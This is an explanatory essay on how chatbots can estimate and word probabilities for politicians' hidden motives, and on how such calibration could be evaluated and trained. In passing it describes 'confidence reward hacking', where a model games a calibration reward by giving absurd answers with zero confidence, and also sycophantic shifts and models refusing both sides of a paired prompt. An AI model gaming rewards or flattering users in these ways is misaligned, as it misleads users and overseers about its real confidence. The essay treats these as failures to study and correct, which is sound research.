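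Describing every possible mixture of motives would overwhelm a short answer, but the chatbot should make clear whether it is estimating the chance that a motive was the main one or that it played any part. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the inflation figures were the main motive, and that they played a smaller part in a third of the cases where something else was. The chance that they played some part is then 50% plus a third of the other 50%, or about 67%. If a user asks "did the inflation figures have anything to do with it?", the chatbot should answer with the 67% estimate.

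### Three answers in three days

A good short answer gives the known facts, the stated reason, and a ranking of the explanations, and shows how firm the estimate is. It also includes the important gaps in the evidence and the findings that would change the estimate. Murphy's forecasting system kept a similar record as it searched, listing a probability, a confidence level, the evidence on each side, and open questions. The record made two of three models more accurate and did not clearly help the third. ODNI asks analysts to put their main message first, and chatbots should do the same.

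In the first hours, the chatbot might write:

> It's too early to say why the president dismissed the head of the statistics office this morning, three days before the office was due to publish inflation figures. The president's office says the head overspent, but it hasn't released any accounts. Based on what usually lies behind dismissals like this one, my rough guesses for the main reason are 35% that the president wanted to give the job to a political ally, 30% that it really was overspending, 25% that the president wanted influence over the figures, and 10% that it was something else. I haven't found the name of a successor or any record of the spending. Signs that someone was already looking into the budget would support the official reason. A delay to the inflation figures would suggest that they were the reason for the dismissal.

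After the news of the audit:

> The official reason now looks more likely than not to be the main one. A newspaper has revealed that auditors began examining the office's spending two months before the dismissal, so the complaint about overspending wasn't invented this week. I've raised the probability of that explanation from 30% to about 56%. I put a job for an ally at 22%, influence over the inflation figures at 16% and something else at 6%. My confidence is still fairly low, because I don't know what the auditors found or who asked for the audit. The official reason would look weaker if the president's office ordered the audit, if the auditors found nothing wrong, or if the inflation figures don't come out on time.

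After the postponement:

> The most likely main motive is now influence over the inflation figures, at about 50%. The government has postponed the figures without explaining why, which is what you'd expect if the president wanted control over them. The official reason, overspending, is still a serious possibility at about 30%, because the audit began long before the dismissal. I put giving the job to an ally at 17% and any other motive at 3%. I have low confidence in this ranking. If you think this president often rewards allies and rarely interferes with statistics, overspending comes out slightly ahead. I don't know who ordered the delay or whether the figures were ready. An order from the president's office would make influence over the figures more likely as the motive, and a request from the statistics office's own staff would make it less likely.

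In the second and third answers, the chatbot explains what changed since the previous answer and gives the user something to look out for. The postponement is one of the signs it named on the first day. Naming signs in advance matters because a chatbot that explains only afterwards why an event fits its theory could make almost any event fit.

### When the user says it's obvious

Suppose the user replies to the third answer that the president is obviously cooking the books and the chatbot should admit it. A good reply might be:

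> You may be right that this was about the figures. That's the most likely explanation I have, but I'd put it at about 50%, because the audit started two months before the dismissal and an office that has just lost its leader might miss a deadline anyway. Even if someone wanted influence over the figures, that wouldn't mean they had falsified them, and I haven't seen evidence that anyone has. If you have a source for who ordered the delay, I'll take another look.

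The chatbot agrees with the part that the evidence supports, without moving its estimate to 40% to show independence or to 70% to please the user. It also treats "cooking the books" as a stronger claim than the one it has been estimating. Someone who insisted that overspending was obviously the reason should get the same percentages. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to check this by comparing a model's revised probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier estimates.

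After the postponement, an overconfident chatbot might have written, "The president fired the statistics chief to hide bad inflation numbers. The overspending story was a pretext, and the delay proves it." This answer treats a 50% chance as a certainty and claims the numbers were bad, which nobody outside the office knows. The delay doesn't prove that motive, since it had a 10% or 15% chance of happening under the other motives.

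An empty hedge fails in the opposite way: "The president's motives may be complex. Some people point to overspending, while others suspect political reasons. Without more information, it is impossible to know." The chatbot could give this same answer on all three days, so the user would learn nothing from the audit or the postponement.

Vague answers may also reduce users' trust in a chatbot without improving their judgements. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier research in which hedging lowered people's confidence in an AI's answers and their willingness to accept them, but did not improve accuracy. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a study in which more than 10,000 people in 12 countries read COVID statistics. Adding a numerical range slightly reduced their trust in the statistics and did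 not affect their trust in the source. Saying only that the true number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

A percentage may help people notice when an AI is wrong, though the evidence is thin. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its predicted probability and 16.2% when they read a language model's explanation. The study did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, and overall accuracy did not clearly differ.

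### Words or percentages?

People tend to prefer words when they express their own uncertainty, but they prefer numbers when they have to act on someone else's judgment. Dhami and Mandel's review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022), concludes that precise numbers are clearer, easier to combine and easier to check later. It also finds little support for the idea that people who are bad at maths do better with words, because they interpret words less consistently too. But it accepts that words are often good enough in everyday conversation, and may even be ideal. A Full Fact briefing warns that numbers make some readers stop paying attention.

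Words work better than percentages when the differences between the percentages are too small to mean anything. Fairfield and Charman cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that a shift from even odds to five to four is about the smallest anyone can reliably judge. In the first hours, the explanation involving an ally leads the one involving overspending by 35% to 30%, a smaller difference than Good's minimum. A chatbot could say that three explanations are about equally likely without depriving the user of anything. Words also suit someone who asks in passing and wants one sentence. After the postponement, that sentence might be "Probably the inflation figures or overspending, and I lean towards the figures." Someone who has to act on the answer, such as a bond trader, should get the percentages.

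Models may not use words like "possible" as people do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the numerical meanings that people give to 115 expressions of uncertainty with how models use them. Models often wrote "possible" when they were considerably more certain than a person using that word would be. A number beside the word lets the reader see the difference. Models can apparently learn either format, since *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a model trained to give numbers did about as well as models trained to use words.

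If a chatbot uses both a word and a number to express a probability, it should put the number first. Dhami and Mandel describe research in which forecasters who wrote "unlikely, 20%" lost more credibility after a wrong forecast than those who gave the number before the word. Some readers take one end of a range such as "26% to 50%" as the true value, and others take its width as a measure of confidence, so a range may not show them that the answer depends on the priors. Giving one number and explaining in the next sentence what would change it is clearer.

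The word "unlikely" is a particular problem when there are more than two explanations. After the postponement, overspending has a 30% chance, which is "unlikely" on ODNI's scale, yet it is the second most likely of the four explanations. With the other observer's priors, it would be the most likely at 38% and still count as "unlikely". In the first hours, every explanation would be "unlikely" or "very unlikely" on this scale, although one of them must be true. A user who reads that the official reason is unlikely may well conclude that the president lied.

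Experiments suggest that readers take "unlikely" this way. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked 481 people in Britain to complete a sentence about a possible flood. When the sentence used "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why the flood would not happen. When it used "a small possibility", only 20% did, although people thought the two phrases meant similar probabilities, about 24% and 19%. In another experiment, people thought a forecast of rising temperatures rested on weaker evidence if it used "unlikely".

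The choice of word can also depend on the previous estimate. Juanchich and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tended to call a 30% probability "unlikely" if someone had just said 50%, but "a chance" if they had just said 10%. A chatbot that has lowered its estimate for overspending from 56% to 30% may therefore dismiss it as "unlikely".

"Likely" can mislead in the other direction. In *What is a "likely" amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) showed people a chart of 100 exam questions about eight countries and said an examiner would draw one question at random. Britain was the subject of 25 questions, and 89% of participants said a question about Britain was "likely". Four less common countries together also had 25 questions, but only 40% said a question about one of them was "likely". People seem to use the word for whatever stands out from the alternatives. Yet in other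 experiments in the paper, people who had chosen a "likely" range of outcomes often gave it a probability of 60–70% when the true figure was below 50%.

A chatbot that called the ally explanation "likely" on the first day would be following ordinary usage, but some users would think it meant 60% or more. It can avoid this by saying "the most likely of the four, but still probably not the main reason". For overspending after the postponement, it can say "about a three in ten chance, which makes it the second most likely explanation".

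## How could one tell whether a model's attributions are calibrated?

To measure whether a chatbot's probabilities for hidden motives are calibrated, researchers have to sort many of its claims into true and false. This is usually impossible. Anyone can check a rain forecast the next day, but the true motive behind a political act seldom comes out, and may take decades when it does. Researchers therefore need substitutes for an answer key, all of which can mislead them.

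### How to score a probability

If the true motive is known, a common way to score a model's probabilities is the Brier score. Each possible motive is assigned 1 if it was the true one and 0 if it was not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the model gave. This penalty runs from 0 for complete confidence in the right motive to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong one.

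In the invented case of the dismissed statistics chief, the chatbot ended with probabilities of 30% for overspending, 50% for the inflation figures, 17% for an ally and 3% for something else. Suppose these are its real probabilities, but it reports 5%, 90%, 4% and 1% to sound more decisive.

| True main motive | Chance, by the model's own beliefs | Penalty for reporting those beliefs | Penalty for the decisive report |
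|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending | 30% | 0.77 | 1.71 |
| The figures | 50% | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| An ally | 17% | 1.03 | 1.73 |
| Something else | 3% | 1.31 | 1.79 |
| Expected penalty | | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The decisive report scores better if the figures were the motive, but much worse if they weren't. The model can't lower its expected penalty by reporting numbers that differ from its true beliefs, and statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. A test that only gave a point for naming the right motive would score a 50% guess and a 90% guess the same.

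Checking calibration also takes many cases. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 25 claims at 70%, from 13 to 22 could easily prove true. With 400 claims, the share that prove true should fall between about 65% and 75%.

### Archives, trials and leaks

Government records are the most obvious source to check a model's attributions against. The White House tapes showed why Nixon wanted the FBI held back, and evidence of motive is rarely better than that. But the cases in which such records come out are not a representative sample. People leak documents that embarrass someone, and few would risk their job to leak a memo proving that a minister had told the truth. Prosecutors bring the cases they expect to win, and they usually have to prove intent rather than motive, so a conviction may not establish the motive.

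Suppose 200 out of 1,000 official explanations are pretexts. If records eventually expose 30% of the pretexts but confirm only 5% of the honest explanations, the cases with known answers will consist of 60 pretexts and 40 honest explanations. A model that gave every case a 60% chance of being a pretext would look calibrated on those 100 cases, even though the true rate among all 1,000 was 20%.

Another drawback of old cases is that a model's training text probably includes how they ended. A model asked why Nixon did something in June 1972 can repeat what the tapes revealed two years later. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) faced this problem in *Dutch Books for Language Models* when they asked models to forecast stock returns. They chose trading days after the release of their main model, GPT-OSS-120B, but warn that several newer models may have seen the results. Changing the names in a famous case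 doesn't help much, because a burglary at a party's headquarters is still recognisable. Researchers could instead record a model's answer before an archive opens and score it afterwards, but the archive might not open until long after the model's developer has retired it.

### Why did the United States invade Iraq?

Even open records may not settle a motive. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) describes how scholars still disagreed about the reason twenty years after the March 2003 invasion. The "security school" argues that President George W. Bush mainly wanted to protect the country after the September 11 attacks and sincerely believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The "hegemony school" argues that the weapons were mainly a pretext and that the main aim was to preserve or extend American dominance.

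The two schools disagree partly about how far to trust stated reasons. The security school generally accepts officials' stated motives unless clear evidence contradicts them. The hegemony school objects that officials have strong incentives to deny less flattering motives. The officials' accounts also conflict. Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, emphasise the fear of another attack in their memoirs, but George Tenet, who ran the CIA, doubted that the weapons were even the principal cause.

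In 2016, a British inquiry published many documents, including Prime Minister Tony Blair's correspondence with Bush. In October 2001, Blair had written that "we can devise a strategy for Saddam deliverable at a later date". The historian Melvyn Leffler, of the security school, takes the correspondence as evidence that neither leader was rushing to war, while Ahsan Butt, of the hegemony school, takes it as evidence that they decided on war very soon after the attacks, perhaps the same day. Scholars still have only a fraction of the relevant records, but Stieb warns that more documents won't necessarily lead the two schools to agree.

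If researchers used this case to test a model, the score would depend on whose account they treated as correct. A model that gave security a 60% chance of being the main motive and hegemony 40% would get a Brier penalty of 0.32 under Leffler's account and 0.72 under Butt's. The motives may also have overlapped, since a government can seek security through dominance. A fairer test would leave the main motive unscored and ask narrower questions that can be answered from documents, such as when Bush first ordered plans for an invasion.

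### Expert panels and later events

A panel of experts can give an answer much sooner than an archive. But experts disagree about Iraq, and the leaders and advisers Yarhi-Milo studied often disagreed in line with their prior beliefs despite having the same facts. Scoring a model against a panel's average would reward it for predicting what experts think, whether or not they are right.

Expert panels are more useful for judging whether an answer follows from the evidence available that day. The experts should see the same evidence as the model, without the politician's name or party, and write down their own probabilities before they see the model's. If ten experts give an electoral motive probabilities between 20% and 80%, a model that gives it 95% is probably overconfident.

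Researchers can also use later events that are more likely under one motive than another. In the Iraq debate, the hegemony school asks why an administration worried about weapons and terrorism didn't focus on North Korea, which had a more advanced weapons programme, or Iran, which supported terrorism more actively. But a desire for dominance doesn't easily explain why the United States waited until after September 11 instead of invading in 1998, when weapons inspectors left Iraq.

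Scholars made these arguments after the events, but a model can make predictions in advance. Suppose a chatbot gives a 50% chance that the president dismissed the statistics chief to influence the inflation figures. It also gives a 70% chance that the new chief will change how the office calculates inflation within a year if that was the motive, and a 10% chance if it was not. It should then forecast the change at 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, and anyone can score that forecast a year later.

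But the forecast tests the motive only indirectly. A model could also reach 40% by giving the motive a 20% probability, and the change an 80% probability if the motive was real and 30% if it was not. Outside experts could reduce this problem by fixing the probability of the change under each motive before the test. The forecast would then depend only on how probable the model thought the motive was, though any error in the experts' probabilities would distort the result.

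### Cases with known intentions

Researchers know the intentions in a case if they assign them. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this with a word game in *Inferring Latent Intentions*. In their framework, attributional natural language inference (Att-NLI), a model picks the intention that best explains what someone has said or done, then works out what follows from it.

In the game, five of six players get the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, gets a related one, such as "apple". Players see only their own word, so no one knows at first who the spy is, including the spy. They take turns describing their word in a sentence, without lying, and then vote someone out. The spy wins by surviving until only two players are left.

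Spies that inferred the players' roles before acting won 13.75% of their games on average, compared with 9.58% for spies that didn't. Giving the spies that inferred roles software that checks logical proofs raised this to 17.08%. If everyone had voted at random, the spy would have reached the last two in about a third of games, so the other players were evidently noticing real clues.

These results don't measure calibration. A spy can win by giving vague descriptions, and the researchers' "attributional score" measures how closely a player's descriptions resemble the majority's word and the other players' descriptions, without using any stated probabilities. Researchers could fix this by asking every player, before each vote, how likely each of the others is to be the spy, and calculating a Brier score from the answers. The game would still be very different from politics because it has only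 two hidden roles and forbids lying. The four models in the study, including GPT-4o, are also old.

A closer imitation would be a simulated government in which each minister has a secret aim and must announce a public reason. The designers would know the aims they assigned, but they would also decide how often ministers lie. A model calibrated in a simulation where half of the announcements were pretexts might be far too suspicious in a country where a tenth are. Researchers should therefore vary the rate and check whether the model adjusts.

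### Tests that need no answer key

Researchers can find some faults by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. They can change a detail that shouldn't matter and check whether the answer stays the same, or change one that should matter and check whether the answer moves in the right direction.

One option is to swap the actors in an event and check whether the model's answer changes. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, gave seven models 5,600 pairs of invented conflicts in which only the aggressor and target were swapped. A grading model scored the differences between the paired answers from 0 to 15. For all seven models, the answers differed more for countries in real conflict or tension than for fictional countries and countries without recent conflicts, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The questions were mainly about law, but the method could work for motives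 too. An evaluator could describe the same border closure twice, change only the president's party, and compare the probabilities the model gives for each motive.

Models often vary their answers for no good reason, so Abboud and colleagues also measured how much the answers changed when they reworded the opening sentence but kept the same countries. Swapping real rivals made a difference 1.24 points larger than rewording did. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for uneven treatment of real rivals partly because it often refused both versions, which treats the countries equally but doesn't help the user.

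Swapping the politicians' names can't show which of the two answers was right, or whether both were wrong. The test also works only if the names carry no relevant information, and they often do when the question is about motives. If one president has closed borders before three elections and another never has, a model should give different answers about them. Evaluators can avoid this problem by inventing both politicians and describing their records in the question.

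Swapping the user's politics is simpler, because a user's politics are almost never evidence about the president. In Abboud and colleagues' version, stating the user's nationality often changed the answers, but overall they favoured the user's country only slightly. This kind of test can detect sycophancy, but not a model that misleads everyone in the same way.

Rewording the question shows how stable an answer is, though a stable answer may still be wrong. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models were tested on 24 political issues and kept the same position under every method of prompting in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models for neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages and measured where each passage fell between the model's own arguments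 for and against. They found that 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language. The requests also differed in format and subtopic, so wording alone probably accounts for less than that. Still, one answer is a poor guide to what a model usually tells people.

One can test whether a model responds to the right evidence by adding details to a story and checking whether the motives it attributes change. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about an employee who discovers that colleagues have given customers misleading advice and either reports them or keeps quiet. They had Gemma 4 12B complete a sentence about why he acted as he did. The model mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 0–1% of its completions. When the story also said that he had a grudge, the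 share rose to 55–93%, depending on what he did. With an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair instead, it was 0–7%.

The model therefore responded strongly to relevant evidence and hardly at all to the armchair. That doesn't show whether either set of figures is right. People who read the original story mentioned such a motive in 8.5–16.3% of their answers, but the employee is fictional, so there is no true motive to check those answers against. To judge whether a model's answer changed by the right amount, evaluators need to know how strong the new evidence is. They could state, for example, how often people with and without grudges report their colleagues.

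Wu and Shi also trained simple detectors, called linear probes, to recognise each motive from the model's internal activity. They compared the probes' readings with the model's ratings of the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague for fraud. The ratings were higher than the readings for duty and concern for others, but the two did not clearly differ for self-interest or the wish to harm. Probes might therefore help detect when a model overstates a flattering motive, but they require access to the model's internals, and a reading isn't proof of the true motive.

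Evaluators can also make the evidence worse and check whether the model becomes less confident. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) had three models explain German parties' positions from supplied passages, and graded the explanations for faithfulness, impartiality and suitable confidence. The average score was 97% when the evidence was clear, 86% when it was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when two passages contradicted each other. For a question about a motive, evaluators could remove an adviser's memo or add a second memo that contradicts it.

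A model's probabilities must also be coherent, or consistent with one another. Suppose a chatbot, asked about each motive in a separate conversation, gives the four motives probabilities of 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 145%. If it bought a $1 bet on each motive at those prices, the seller would collect $1.45 and pay out $1 whichever one was the main motive. A set of bets that guarantees one side a profit is called a Dutch book. Evaluators can use the size of that profit to measure incoherence even if nobody ever discovers the motive.

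*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a similar measure for selected rules, such as that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. Andrews and Sarkar checked all the logical constraints on a set of related forecasts. Across 15 models, the guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked. Irrelevant remarks, such as the user mentioning a phone battery at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Its incoherence almost disappeared when it gave all 14 probabilities in one reply.

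Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that always gave the most sinister motive 100% and the rest 0% would be perfectly coherent. The more coherent models tended to forecast returns more accurately, but their Brier scores differed little, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216 on the version of the score for a single yes-or-no event.

### Why even-handedness is not calibration

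Anthropic's paired-prompts test, released in November 2025, measures political even-handedness. It contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the dataset as covering nine types of task. The two requests in a pair come from opposing political sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one is for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other is for an argument that it weakens healthcare. A grading model compares the depth and quality of the two answers and checks whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

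*Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) gives Claude's score as 94%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 2025 test covered American topics, and it used single requests, so it couldn't measure how models respond when a user keeps pressing.

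Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude and its competitors, which could have biased the grades. *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the company checked them by having OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down.

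Amayuelas and colleagues applied Anthropic's criteria with three grading models from other companies. On the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed. Cohere's Command-A rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two did. Changing the grader can therefore shift a score by far more than the few points that separate the leading models. The graders agreed on which topics were worst, so their comparisons may be more reliable than their absolute scores. Human graders can help check the models' grades. In Abboud and colleagues' study, two people agreed with each other more than with the main grading model, although the difference was modest on randomly chosen pairs.

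A perfect score on paired prompts would not show that a model is calibrated, because the test mostly measures how well the model helps each side. A model can argue equally well that the president wanted votes and that he wanted to stop smugglers without being able to estimate which is true.

A model should also apply the same standards of evidence to every party, which will sometimes lead it to suspect one more than another. Suppose presidents from two parties each give 50 suspicious explanations, and 30 of one party's and 10 of the other's are pretexts. A model that gave every explanation a 40% chance of being a pretext would treat the parties identically and be calibrated overall, but it would have ignored any stronger evidence in the first party's cases. As Axios points out, models that focus on accuracy can look biased when the facts favour one side.

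### Grading the reasoning

Evaluators can also grade an answer's reasoning without knowing the true motive. ODNI has a rating scale for checking intelligence reports against the standards in Directive 203. Raters mark eight of the scale's nine items from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). They mark the ninth, on accurate judgements, as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". Two raters agree on the marks and a third checks them.

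The SWARM Project, a research group at the University of Melbourne, found that raters working alone often disagreed, but that combining three independent ratings gave reasonably consistent results. Its members say that some items on the scale combine different skills, such as describing sources and describing methods, while others overlap. They also say that checking every item is slow, and that the guidance may be too brief for novices and too restrictive for experts. They note that the scale has no rule for an overall score, and that if raters added up the marks, a report with hopeless logic could still get 21 out of 24.

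Another criticism is that tired raters may reward a report for mentioning assumptions without checking whether they are the important ones. This is a serious problem when rating chatbots, which can easily add a polished paragraph about assumptions to any answer. Peters and colleagues left graders less room for interpretation by having them answer yes-or-no questions about each reply and applying the scoring rules afterwards. A grader could, for example, check whether an answer names a finding that would lower its main estimate. But a reply could get full marks for reasoning even if it gave a motive a 90% probability when the evidence supported 50%, so evaluators need to score the probabilities too.

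### A feasible test

A university or an independent evaluator could combine these methods with current technology. The main part might be 400 cases with invented countries and politicians, so that no model could have seen the answers. The designers would assign the motives at random and decide how likely each clue was under each motive. They could then calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule and distinguish a badly judged answer from an unlucky one. The rate of pretexts would vary from 10% in some groups of cases to 50% in others, and the model would see a few resolved examples from each group. The model would give probabilities for all the motives in one reply, and the evaluators would calculate Brier scores and check calibration at each level of probability.

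They would then repeat 100 of the cases in five altered versions:

- the president belongs to the other party
- the user supports the other party
- the question uses different words
- the user adds an irrelevant remark
- there is one more clue, whose strength the designers know

Asking the original and the five altered versions five times each would produce 3,000 answers, less than 1% of the 365,100 that Andrews and Sarkar collected. The repeated answers to the original question would show how much a model's answers vary when the question stays the same. In some cases, the evaluators could also ask about each motive separately to see whether the probabilities still add up to 100%.

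Invented cases can't show how a model performs on real news, so evaluators should also test it on about 200 real events. On the first evening of each event, they would save the available reports and give the model only those. The model would estimate how likely each motive was and forecast later events that would be more likely under one motive than another. Most of these forecasts could be scored within a year. The evaluators would score the motive estimates only when later records convinced experts from both political sides, and they would publish how many cases remained unresolved.

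If models grade the answers, people should check a random sample of the grades without knowing which model wrote each answer. Evaluators should report each part's results separately, because a single total could hide a model that handles evidence well but changes its estimates to suit the user. They should also keep some cases secret, in case companies train their models on the published ones.

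## How could a model be trained to attribute motives with calibration?

To correct a chatbot's overconfidence about motives, its developer has to change how it is trained, because much of today's training rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should always guess. Suppose a model assigns a 45% chance to the claim that the president closed the border crossing to win votes. Under the exam's scoring, giving that motive earns 0.45 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, and the model gains nothing by mentioning its doubts.

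Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. On such tests, a model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain scores lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a mistake in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model is told to answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a wrong answer should lose 3 points. In general, the penalty for a threshold *t* is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). A model that puts 45% on the election as the motive would then average 0.45 − 0.55 × 3 = −1.2 points by naming it, so it should say that it doesn't know. This removes the incentive to bluff, but the user no longer sees how the model ranks the possible motives. Developers can keep the ranking by rewarding the model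 for the accuracy of the probabilities it gives each motive.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, give an answer and state its confidence in that answer. They then adjusted the model to earn more of this reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. The first term rewards correctness, and the second is a Brier penalty for misplaced confidence.

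Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to the president having dismissed the statistics chief to gain influence over the inflation figures, and a 30% probability to the motive having been overspending. The table shows the expected result of four possible answers.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figures | 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
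| The figures | 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 |
| Overspending | 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| An absurd motive | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model does best by naming the likeliest motive and stating its real confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that this holds in general.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 trivia questions, and removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer many of them. Accuracy was 63.0% with a reward for correctness alone and 62.1% with the new reward. But the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 37 percentage points with the correctness-only reward and 3 with the new one. On six other sets of questions, the error was 40 points before training, 46 after training with the correctness-only reward, and 21 after training with the new one. An error of 21 points is still large, and the model sometimes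 gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

The balance between the two terms matters. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence would lose 0.25 points on average, while an absurd answer given with zero confidence would lose nothing. Keeping both terms but doubling the penalty would create a similar problem. A model whose best guess had a 45% chance of being right would average −0.045 points by reporting that confidence honestly, so an absurd answer with zero confidence would again score better. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They found that it can happen in training on ordinary question sets, and worked out which rewards prevent it.

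A question about motives needs several answers, each with a probability. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three answers at once. In one example, it listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. On medical cases, its lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate answers from a model trained to give one, but its first choice was right less often (43% against 55%).

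On trivia questions with missing information, the model tended to give three answers whose probabilities added up to 100%, even though the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. A chatbot with the same habit would divide all the probability among motives such as stopping smugglers, winning votes and putting pressure on the neighbouring country, and leave none for a customs order that went wrong. Training should therefore include cases in which the true motive is not an obvious one.

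### Training the wording

A reader may draw a stronger conclusion from an answer's prose than its stated probabilities justify. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines a text as calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions. To train for this kind of calibration, a developer can have a reader estimate the probability of an electoral motive after reading the chatbot's answer, score that estimate against the truth, and use the score to reward the chatbot.

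Suppose the evidence supports 45% confidence in a motive, but a paragraph about the polls leaves the reader at 70%. Under the yes-or-no version of the Brier score, the expected penalty rises from about 0.25 to 0.31, even if every sentence is true. This method could therefore penalise superficial hedging that a check of individual sentences would miss.

Nobody can hire enough people to read every draft during training, so this method relies on another model to stand in for them, and that model may not read as people do. If it takes "unlikely" to mean 30%, while many people take the word as a reason to dismiss the explanation, the chatbot will learn wording that suits the stand-in rather than those people. Developers would need to check the stand-in regularly against people from different political camps.

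Tan and colleagues describe a more recent method, from 2026, that attaches a confidence to each sentence and rewards the model based on that confidence and whether a grader judges the sentence correct. This makes errors easier to locate, but it works only for sentences a grader can check, such as "The order is dated Tuesday." A grader usually can't check a claim about motive, such as "the president wanted votes."

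### Learning from forecasts

News events provide a large supply of uncertain questions whose answers later become known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software. For each question, the model received headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. The researchers scored that probability against the outcome and adjusted the model to make its better-scoring answers more likely.

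On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier penalty of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model of the time. Its calibration error was 6.2 points, compared with 9.3 for o1. Polymarket's prices did better than both models, with a penalty of 0.151 and an error of 4.3 points.

A standard training algorithm can also push a model toward extreme forecasts. It compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread, so a huge mistake counts for little more than a small one. A model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 100%. Removing the division cut that share to 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, so the researchers had to add penalties for both.

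Later work has improved the questions, the rewards and the search for evidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B with five proper scoring rules, which in theory all reward honesty equally. Calibration error fell from 11.0 points before training to between 4.3 and 9.5, with the lowest error under a logarithmic rule.

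AI forecasters now do about as well as very good human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest that summer, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which was not a statistically significant difference. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about another contest. These results don't show how much of the progress came from training on forecasts, because bots can also improve through newer models, better searches or averaging.

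### Would forecasting skill carry over to motives?

Good forecasters and good judges of motives both start from a base rate, count a repeated report only once, and reserve 95% confidence for strong evidence. If training a model to forecast elections and prices builds these habits, they might carry over to judging why the president closed a crossing. Chandak and colleagues found that their forecasting training also improved calibration on general knowledge and science questions.

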